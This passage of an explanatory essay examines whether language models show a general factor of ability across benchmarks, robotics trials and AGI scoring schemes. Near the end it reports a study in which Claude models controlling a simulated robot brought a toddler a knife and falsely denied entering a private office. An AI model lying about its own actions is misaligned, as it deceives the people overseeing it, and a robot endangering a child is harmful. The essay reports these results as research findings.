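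Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. Date explained about half of the differences between models on the largest factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of common variance by 14.9 points, from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. Zhu had decided beforehand that only a drop of at least 15 points would confirm the hypothesis, and reported that the hypothesis had failed. The margin of error, which runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33, matters more than the near miss. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24 points. Parallel analysis still retained one factor after the adjustment.

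Krakauer found something similar in a much smaller sample. After he removed a straight-line time trend from the five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. All ten correlations between the tests remained positive and averaged 0.71. A model that scores above the trend on one of these tests therefore tends to score above it on the others.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

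In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer divided language models into four periods and analysed their scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component's share of the variance rose to 92 percent in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64 percent after models that reason at length before answering arrived. He suggests that developers had begun to specialise and that a second dimension was emerging.

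The table gives his figures, with a correction in the last column.

| Period | Models | First component | Variance of second component, as published | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

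The published figures for the second component cannot all be right. Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4. If the first component accounts for 79 percent of that, or 3.16, only 0.84 is left for the others, yet the paper reports 1.24 for the second component. Krakauer's method standardises the scores by dividing by the number of models, *n*, but calculates their correlations by dividing by *n* − 1. This mismatch is the likely cause, because it inflates every component by a factor of *n* / (*n* − 1), which is 1.5 for three models and 1.33 for four.

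Correcting the inflation gives 0.83 for the first period, which fits the space available, and matches the values in the paper's appendix for the two middle periods. The percentages for the first component don't change, because the error inflates all components equally. But the paper reports that the second component exceeded the usual threshold of 1 in both the first and last periods, and after correction it does so only in the last.

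The last period has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. It is also too few to show that the first factor weakened. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on these four tests, the first component still explained at least 64 percent of the variance in one shuffle out of 20. Four models would produce even larger components by chance. The average correlation in the last period was 0.43, and a single correlation of that size among four models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98.

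The earlier decline, from 92 to 80 percent, has slightly better support. On five tests, with seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 percent. The samples are still tiny, and a correlation of 0.73 among seven models could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.96. The average test score also rose from 59 to 80 percent. If more of the later models were close to full marks, that alone could have weakened the correlations, even without any specialisation.

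When Krakauer pooled the models and added them one at a time in order of release, the first component always explained at least 90 percent of the variance on the four tests. Its share peaked at 95.5 percent in early 2024 and ended at 93.3 percent. This result doesn't refute his account, because pooling keeps the older models in the sample and so hides a recent change. A proper test would need several dozen independent models from each period and tests equally hard for both groups.

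### What a single dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's data contain weak evidence of a second dimension. The second component had high weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, doing office work and building factories in a video game, and negative weights on understanding video, solving visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

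Epoch AI called this dimension "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflected Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming and agent work. The component was only borderline significant under parallel analysis. It also describes models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence of how Claude compares with its rivals now. Still, it illustrates that a factor in AI models can come from a company's commercial priorities, a source with no obvious counterpart in studies of people.

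Vision may be a larger gap. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models had to find the missing piece in a grid of patterns, search boxes without reopening the wrong ones, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Their average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 ordinary benchmarks, so performance on unfamiliar tests can depend heavily on whatever the usual ones share.

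The image version of the pattern test was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. It correlated at 0.87 with another set of abstract visual puzzles among the six models that had scores on both. With ten models, the interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could still be substantial. The main factor studies offer little to compare with this result. Ilić and Gignac had no visual tests, and Zhu left the leaderboard's only image benchmark out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it.

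In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They repeatedly drew samples of questions, fitted each structure and checked how accurately it predicted answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | Accuracy on held-back answers | Average error |
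|---|---:|---:|
| One general factor only | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| General factor above six benchmark factors | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| General factor plus six separate benchmark factors | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| General factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The bifactor model, with a general factor and six separate ones, did best. Its lead over a model with six unrelated factors was very small, because a language model's other answers on a benchmark already predict most of what can be predicted about its next answer there. But unrelated factors cannot explain why the benchmarks correlate, and the model that used only those factors fitted the correlations worst. Even after accounting for all the factors, Hardy and colleagues found groups of questions whose answers still correlated, as happens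 when several questions are near-duplicates.

Zhu also tested whether models' results on other benchmarks predict their performance on tests that resemble paid work. Four of the 12 benchmarks were of this kind, covering professional assignments, work in a computer terminal and customer service. Zhu held back each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from other information about the same models. Release date and size explained 46 percent of the variance, a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77 percent, and three factors explained 81 percent.

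The general average is therefore much more informative about a model than its age and size are. This is better evidence of a useful general dimension than a large first component is, because it involves predicting scores that the analyst had set aside. However, the other three work benchmarks remained among the 11 predictors, so part of the success may come from using similar tests. The small extra gain from using three factors is less certain, because it disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were also less accurate overall.

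### Whether benchmarks measure what their labels say

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant evidence using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. For example, they checked whether scores on two reasoning tests agree more with each other than with scores on a knowledge test. They dropped eight benchmarks because the top models' lead was too small or formatting problems had distorted the scores. The rest covered four kinds of capability (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation) and seven aspects of safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests.

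The capability tests agreed well with others that had the same label, but often agreed just as well with tests that had a different one. Only the summarisation tests were distinct from the rest. The researchers also predicted models' answers to individual questions, assuming first one ability and then two behind each pair of benchmarks. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, the second ability improved accuracy by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, slightly less than the 0.016 improvement for pairs of reasoning benchmarks.

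This result fits a strong general factor, but it doesn't rule out distinct abilities beneath it. Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability before comparing the labels, a limitation they acknowledge. If *g* raises every correlation to about 0.7, a genuine difference between reasoning and knowledge may be too small to notice. To find out, an analyst would have to subtract the general factor and check whether the reasoning tests still correlated with each other.

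Desai and colleagues classified benchmarks by whether they used multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, or free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When the researchers only separated benchmarks graded by a language model from all the others, the label no longer helped predict agreement. Some of what looks like an ability in a factor analysis may therefore be skill with a format, or the tendencies of a particular kind of grader.

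Individual benchmarks can also measure something other than what they are meant to. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it misreads the question. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, which suggests that a high score partly reflects careful reading.

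The positive manifold did not extend to the safety benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did well on one test and badly on its counterpart. Scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with capability. These benchmarks mostly measure how a model is disposed to behave, so the results don't count against a general factor of ability, but they do mean that a high capability score can't be taken as a sign that a model is safe.

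Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released afterwards, and their findings held in both groups. That date is close to the start of Krakauer's last period, and the samples are several times larger than his. If the general factor had split into separate factors then, the capability tests should have become easier to tell apart among the newer models.

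### How independent the studies are

The number of factors differs widely between studies. Haznitrama and colleagues, Krakauer, and Zhu each retained one factor, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two predicted best, and Kearns kept five. Maimon and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Much of this disagreement comes from the rules for retaining factors and the sizes of the samples. Maimon and colleagues used the lenient Kaiser criterion, while Kearns had thousands of models, enough for even a minor factor to pass a stricter test. In Zhu's sample of 96 models, a second component needed a variance of 1.57 to count and reached 0.91.

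Researchers agree much more about the large first dimension, but their evidence comes from fewer independent sources than there are papers. Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Hardy and colleagues all took their data from Hugging Face, where many entries are closely related. Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A peculiarity of either source, such as a high proportion of questions with short, checkable answers, could appear in several studies.

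All of these analyses also concern work on a computer. Epoch's benchmarks come closest to household chores, with a video game about building factories and puzzles about how objects move, but neither involves handling physical objects. None of the studies included a robot, so it is unknown how strongly making coffee would load on a general factor.

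## What a general factor would and would not show

Krakauer separates the general factor as a statistical pattern, psychometric *g*, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that makes the scores correlate. Factor studies have found the pattern in language models but have not established that such a capacity causes it. The difference matters for predicting what a system will do outside the tests. If one capacity lies behind every score, a machine that has plenty of it should also cope with new kinds of task. If scores correlate only because companies work on many skills at once, even the best model may fail at a task that no company has worked on.

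### Four explanations of *g* in people

Physical fitness is a useful comparison. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, the blogger dynomight (2021) looked at physical tests, such as hand grip and pull-ups, taken by male college students in Michigan. Most of the tests correlated positively and none correlated negatively. It makes sense to call some of these students fitter than others, but that doesn't mean a single organ produces their fitness.

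Charles Spearman thought that all mental tests draw on something like a single source, a "mental energy." Later psychologists suggested that the source was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. On either view, people with more of it do better at everything, which is why the tests correlate.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without a common source. For example, a mind might consist of 1,000 small, unrelated processes, each of which works well in some people and badly in others. If every test draws on 600 of them at random, two tests share about 360 and correlate at 360 / 600 = 0.6, as in the earlier example of four tests. A factor analyst would report that *g* explains 60 percent of the variance in each test, even though this mind contains only small, unrelated processes.

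Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help one another to grow. A child who reads well gets more out of an arithmetic textbook, and working through word problems improves her reading. A simplified version with two abilities is:

reading = reading potential + ⅓ × arithmetic

arithmetic = arithmetic potential + ⅓ × reading

If the two potentials are unrelated and vary equally among children, the finished abilities correlate at 2 × ⅓ / (1 + (⅓)²), which is also 0.6. This account is called mutualism.

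Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's but gives some processes a special role. Nearly every mental test requires executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, while only a few require rotating a shape mentally. The executive processes act as bottlenecks. Someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong however large her vocabulary is, and will lose marks on many other tests for the same reason.

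Thomson, van der Maas and Kovacs accept the statistical factor without treating it as a single capacity. But something with many causes can still be real. A commenter on dynomight's essay compared *g* to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, but its temperature has the same effects whatever the source.

### What could produce the factor in models

Each of these explanations has a counterpart in AI, and AI also has two of its own. According to Krakauer, a factor that reflects a shared mechanism, such as the transformer (the network design behind most language models), would be closer to Spearman's idea. One that reflects shared training data or steady progress over time would be closer to a statistical summary.

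If all companies used the same design and the same text, neither could explain why some models are better than others. Only something that varies between models could, such as how much text a company collects or how well its training procedure works.

Training data could produce a general factor. A large sample of the web contains law, chemistry and cookery, so a company that collects twice as much web text gets roughly twice as much of each subject. Its model may then improve at law and chemistry at the same time, even if learning one doesn't help it learn the other.

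Company budgets could have the same effect. A rich developer can pay for better training in mathematics, programming and French, and its models will then beat a poorer rival's at all three. Krakauer adds that laboratories optimise their models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks. A factor with this origin would cover only the abilities developers had decided to improve, and would not include household chores unless developers had paid to train for them.

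### Experiments that could separate the explanations

All of these accounts can explain the same correlations, so more scores of the same kind will not distinguish between them. Researchers have to change something and see what else changes, which is much easier with models than with children.

Researchers could make 20 copies of one model, then train ten on chess problems and the other ten on an equal amount of text unrelated to any of the tests. They would then compare how the two groups perform at chess, French, arithmetic and spatial puzzles. The explanations predict different results for this comparison.

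| Explanation | Possible counterpart in models | Expected result of training on chess alone |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause | General-purpose processing that works better in some models | Only chess improves, unless the training strengthens the common cause, in which case every test improves |
| Many small processes | Thousands of small skills and pieces of knowledge | Each test improves according to how much it shares with chess |
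| Mutualism | Skills that make other skills easier to learn | Little immediate change elsewhere, but faster learning of other subjects later |
| Overlapping executive processes | Following instructions and keeping track of long problems | Improvement wherever one of these steps was holding the model back |
| Shared training data | Larger collections that contain more of every subject | Only chess improves |
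| Developers improving everything | Budgets that rise for all subjects together | Only chess improves |

If a model's scores improve on several tests, the tests' loadings on *g* help to explain why. Raising *g* by half a standard deviation should raise scores by 0.4 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8, and by 0.2 on a test with a loading of 0.4. If scores rose equally on every multiple-choice test and on no other tests, the model would probably have learned something about the multiple-choice format.

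If only chess improves, three explanations remain, and a second experiment could help separate them. Researchers could train 200 small models and decide at random, separately for each subject, how much law, chemistry and French each model gets. Neither shared data nor company budgets could then make the scores correlate. If the models trained on more law were also better at chemistry, learning law must have helped with chemistry.

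If the correlations vanished, data or budgets would be the more likely source of the factor in commercial models. Spearman's explanation could still be right, because these 200 models would share one design and one training procedure, which a third round would have to vary too. The method is also practical only for small models, and large ones may transfer skills better.

### Why a strong factor does not make any system intelligent

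Researchers have found evidence of a general factor in mice, as Krakauer notes. A mouse that learns one task quickly tends to learn others quickly too. But even the cleverest mouse is far from general intelligence in the sense AI companies mean.

The same is true of the four weak copies described earlier, whose scores correlated perfectly although the best copy failed most of the material.

Factor analysis also leaves out tasks that every system fails. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a trial in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. None of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine. A count of items in the drum would therefore be zero for every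 model, and a measure with no variation can't load on any factor. The models could have a very strong general factor across the other nine tasks even though none of them could do the laundry.

A group of systems can also show no general factor even when one of them is broadly able. In a hypothetical group of 1,000, 999 are specialised programs whose scores on ten tests are unrelated, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 on each test. The remaining system scores 95 on all ten, which makes it broadly able by any ordinary standard, but including it raises the correlation between two tests only from zero to about 0.01. An analyst would find no general factor worth mentioning and might overlook that system.

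### A measure of generality for a single system

In 2021 the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure how general a single system is without comparing it with a population. They reasoned that no system with limited resources can solve everything, so they called a system general if it solves nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty. A specialised system solves some very hard tasks but fails some easy ones.

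To apply the measure, a tester ranks tasks by difficulty and plots the system's success rate at each level. The area under this curve is the system's capability. The tester then calculates how far the curve departs from a sharp drop at a single level:

spread = √(2 × *D* − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Here *D* is the area under a second curve, which shows difficulty multiplied by the success rate. The table compares three imaginary systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

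| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Solves 90% of tasks up to difficulty 5 and 10% above it | 5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Solves half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

The third system might handle the hardest language tasks but no spatial ones. A plain average would give all three the same score. The measure also separates generality from capability. A system that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it would have unlimited generality but a capability of only 1. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, they found that generality and capability do not always go together, and that very specialised systems can be highly capable.

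A system's measured generality depends heavily on the scale of difficulty. Loading a washing machine is easy for most adults, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard. A model that can multiply but can't do the washing will look specialised if difficulty is based on human success rates. If difficulty is based on models' success rates, the same results could look quite general, but the measure would again depend on a population. An erratic system that passes every task on half of its attempts would also get the same generality as the language program, so testers should repeat each task.

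Making one cup of coffee gives a single point on the curve. To use this measure, a tester would need tasks of many kinds at each level of difficulty, including some much easier than making coffee.

### Two models with the same general score

A general factor is useful for prediction only if it predicts performance on tasks other than the tests that revealed it. Zhu had some success in predicting scores on benchmarks that resemble paid work, but Epoch AI has tested models on actual work that its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It judges the results as it would judge a person's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why benchmark scores may be a poor guide to such work. Most benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, companies sometimes train models to pass them, and real work requires a model to gather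 its own context.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were almost level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

A gap of this size is compatible with a strong general factor. If the work tasks had a loading of 0.77 on *g*, two models with the same *g* would typically differ by about 0.9 standard deviations on those tasks, because each model has its own strengths and weaknesses. If models' work scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, an invented figure, about one such pair in five would differ by 17 points or more. Epoch would need results from many more than six models to find out how well the index predicts work.

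The previous generation of the same two model families gave a different result. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that both models averaged 65 percent on the work tasks. Models that nearly tied on the index therefore had equal work scores in one month and widely different ones in the next.

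Robot control reversed the order of the November pair. In the simulated humanoid, Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra well ahead.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |
| Epoch's work tasks | 65% | 82% |
| Artificial Analysis' robot score | 71.0 | 57.5 |

GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Fable 5.2 in 43. An employer who wanted a research assistant and a household that wanted a model to control a robot would do well to choose different models, and the index would not help either of them decide.

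### From text to robots

In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported that the strengths of language models mostly did not yet transfer to robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Anthropic results on one standard set of tasks. Models were getting further through the tasks, but completed at most 5.5 percent of them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) recounts that the company showed the model using a computer and building three-dimensional models of objects such as a car's transmission. This made people wonder about robots. The following week, an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

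Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The model received camera images and the robot's position, and chose where each hand should go next. Ordinary software converted those choices into joint movements without a learned controller. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.3 percent.

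| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

The overall ranking depends on the mixture of tasks. Without the open-ended ones, DM0.5 would have led by about 23.7 to 20.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra also had an advantage because its instructions described each task and how it would be scored. The specialised models did not receive this text. Even so, a general model competing at all is remarkable. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a study from Anthropic's research fellows programme, cites this result and another by Yang and colleagues as cases in which GPT-6 Astra beat the best specialised models at manipulation.

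This is some evidence that the general dimension in language models extends to robots, but it has weaknesses. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.9 percent of attempts with the same software. On the logit scale, a rise from 0.9 to 22.5 percent is as large as a rise from 50 to 97 percent. This jump could come from better general ability or from new training in spatial tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not themselves train the model on robots, but we don't know what OpenAI had already included in its training.

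The second weakness is the small number of models. Zhang and colleagues tested three language models, too few for a useful correlation. Artificial Analysis's trial included nine, which is better, but an observed correlation of 0.6 among nine models would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.90.

Good conduct in text may transfer less well than planning does. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first through written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. As robots, they often failed to understand their surroundings and were much less safe. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private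 office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these rates do not indicate how often such failures would happen in real homes. The two examples also seem to have different causes. A model can learn from a written description that a toddler is present, but a robot has to notice the toddler, so the knife example may reflect poor perception. Process overlap theory fits this case well, since one weak step can spoil performance even when the other steps are good. Poor perception can't fully explain the denials, because the model at least suspected the truth. The denials concern honesty, which a factor of ability does not measure.

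### Reading a coffee test as a measure of *g*

Making coffee combines tasks that suit general models with tasks that suit specialised ones. A language model has a good chance of working out where a stranger keeps the filters. But in the trials by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at pouring liquid into a cup only 4 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the best specialised model. *VICTR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a pilot study with real robot arms. GPT-6 Astra planned capably but was held back by physical execution, where models built for robots still had the advantage.

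A robot that passes Hall's test will quite possibly contain both a general model and a learned controller. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that in several manipulation studies, GPT-6 Astra did better with learned controllers than alone. In some successful cases, the model only prepared the scene so that a controller could make the next movement. If such a pair made coffee, success alone would not show how much each contributed.

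Testers could find out how much success at making coffee depends on the language model by pairing each of five language models with each of five robot bodies and their controllers, then running all 25 pairs in the same kitchens. If the language model explained 36 percent of the variance in success, coffee-making could correlate with the language models' *g* at no more than 0.6, the square root of 0.36. If the body and controller explained nearly all of the variance, the test would mainly measure manual dexterity.

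The task's loading on *g* would also depend on the rules. A house with a hidden kitchen and unlabelled tins would rely more on the language model and probably raise the loading, while a fiddly espresso machine on an otherwise bare counter would probably lower it. The loading estimated from these 25 pairs would not apply to robots that have no language model and were trained only on kitchens.

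## Building a battery and setting a pass mark

A battery of different tests gives a more accurate estimate of general ability than a single test, and it can cover written argument, algebra and long-term memory, which making a cup of coffee does not test. But whoever builds the battery has to choose which abilities to include and a rule for combining the scores, and the same results can pass under one rule and fail under another.

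### A human map of abilities

The best-known battery for AI is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most makers of modern intelligence tests also use. In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, used on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, built up through schooling and experience. His student John Horn added further abilities. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities he found in three levels. Narrow skills, such as repeating a string of digits backwards, are grouped under broad abilities, such as working memory, and the general factor is at the top. Horn never accepted the general factor, although the combined theory carries his name.

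Kevin McGrew later merged the two accounts. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the merged account has over 80 narrow abilities and 16 broad ones, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement and physical dexterity.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 co-authors include McGrew, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It tests ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, and calls the total the AGI score. The test leaves out touch and motor skills because it is meant to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", so a robot that makes coffee would earn no points for pouring it.

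| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
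| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These totals are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish AGI scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published one for a 2026 model. Epoch AI's index gives some idea of how much models have improved: GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. But nobody can convert these figures into AGI scores or tell from them whether a model still scores zero for storing memories.

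Weighting the ten abilities equally also gives some of the skills within them odd weights. A natural-sounding voice earns up to 3 points and planning only 1, the same as keeping a beat.

### DeepMind's profile without a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. It adds two "composite" faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

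Testers would give each system several tasks per faculty, in different formats. The tasks would stay private, and an outside organisation would audit the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, testers would report the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms. They would not add up the ten percentages.

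Most of this is better measurement practice than the AGI score, which compares a model with a stipulated standard rather than a sample of people. But it is still a plan, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with three hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework along with a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to build the missing tests.

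A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would be more consistently able than most of the adults it was compared with. Burnell and colleagues suggest that such a system would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer people are above the median on all ten. If people's scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.5, about as scores on mental tests usually do, only one adult in 11 has this profile.

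The framework covers physical abilities only briefly. It includes control of a robot under generation but merely mentions touch and smell, although Burnell and colleagues note that both would help a system that cooks.

### Averages and minimum scores

A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on long-term memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a nearly identical case, in which a system with such a total would still suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing the whole profile. The system's geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of its ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. The system also fails under any rule that sets a minimum above zero for every ability.

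Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for something between these extremes. The measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

average = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, weak scores pull the result down more, and the formula approaches the geometric mean near 0 and gives the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati calculates the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average of them all. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the total in the table.)

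The next table applies the rules to four imaginary systems, with a minimum of 50 for each ability in the last column.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence measure | Minimum of 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 | Fail |
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90 | 63 | 56 | Fail |
| All ten at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Pass |
| All ten at 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | Fail |

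Raising the score on one ability from 0 to 1 adds 63 points to the geometric mean and 20 to the coherence measure, yet few tests are accurate enough to distinguish 0 from 1. The coherence measure also gives the system with nine perfect scores the same result as one that scores 36 on every ability, and there seems little reason to consider them equally general.

Fourati replaces an exact zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 rather than 0. Using 1 percent instead would give 39. The coherence measure is much less sensitive to this choice and would fall only from 24 to about 22 with a true zero. But it depends heavily on real changes in the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, the coherence measure would more than double, to about 55.

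A minimum for each ability is easier to understand than these averages, but it can be surprisingly strict. If the minimum were set at the tenth percentile, about 40 percent of adults would fail on at least one of the ten faculties, under the same assumptions as before. They would include people whose intelligence nobody doubts. A blind person would fail the minimum for vision. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, would have failed the one for memory storage, although he still scored above average on an intelligence test.

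Molaison also needed care for the rest of his life. A zero for memory may therefore matter a great deal if testers want to claim that someone can run a household alone, even if it matters little to a claim that he is intelligent. Testers should set minimums only for the abilities their claim requires.

Measurement error makes minimums less reliable too. Suppose the minimum is 50 on each of ten abilities, and a system's true level is 55 on all of them, with a typical error of 5 points on each. The system has an 84 percent chance of passing any one of them but only an 18 percent chance of passing all ten. Retakes can let a system pass when it should fail. A system whose true level is 45 on one ability and very high on the rest has a 16 percent chance of passing, which rises above 80 percent if its makers can try ten times. Longer tests would reduce both errors, and testers could allow only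 one registered attempt.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a softer rule. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), they named ten very different tasks and would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. This rule allows for an unlucky failure or two, but the result is the same whichever two tasks the system fails.

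### How much each ability should count

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting abilities equally because abilities support one another. A slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but one that stores nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds compares intelligence to a biological species, whose members share many traits because processes such as reproduction keep those traits together. On this view, testers should give more weight to abilities that other abilities depend on and check whether abilities hold up under strain.

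Reynolds weights the abilities by combining their loadings on *g* in people with judgements about which ones depend on which. Reasoning gets 14 percent of the total, general knowledge and mathematics 13 each, working memory 12, reading and writing together 12, vision and hearing 8 each, the two kinds of long-term memory 7 each, and speed 6. Reynolds offers these weights only as an illustration, and wants testers to publish results with several sets of weights.

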